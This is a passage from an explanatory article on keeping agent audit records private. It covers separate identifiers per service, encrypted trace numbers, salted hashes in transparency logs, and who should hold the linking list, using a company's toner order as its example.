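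The technical solution is to use a different identifier for each service or each delegation, which Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest wherever services don't need to connect their records. Where an auditor does need the connection, the trace number can be encrypted so that the auditor can read it but the services can't. A company can also replace the names of its internal agents with a meaningless code when data leaves the company, and keep the key to the code. The supplier would then know that an agent with valid authority had ordered toner, but not how many other agents had worked on the task.

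Transparency services need particular care because outsiders may be able to read them. The draft proposes registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere. A hash alone gives a short record weak protection, because someone who suspects that the record says "toner, 480 euros" can hash that phrase and compare the results. The record should therefore also contain a random number. Even then, the registration reveals when something happened. Entries every night at two o'clock might show when a company restocks.

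Separate identifiers resolve most of Flanagan's objection with respect to the services. But someone has to keep the list that connects them so that an auditor can trace the 480 euros. Ana's company could keep it, but might then lose it when that suits the company. An outside auditor could keep it instead, but would then hold the most complete record of what Ana and her colleagues have asked their agents to do. Encrypting each entry so that the company and the auditor must both cooperate to read it would reduce both risks, but it would slow an investigation.
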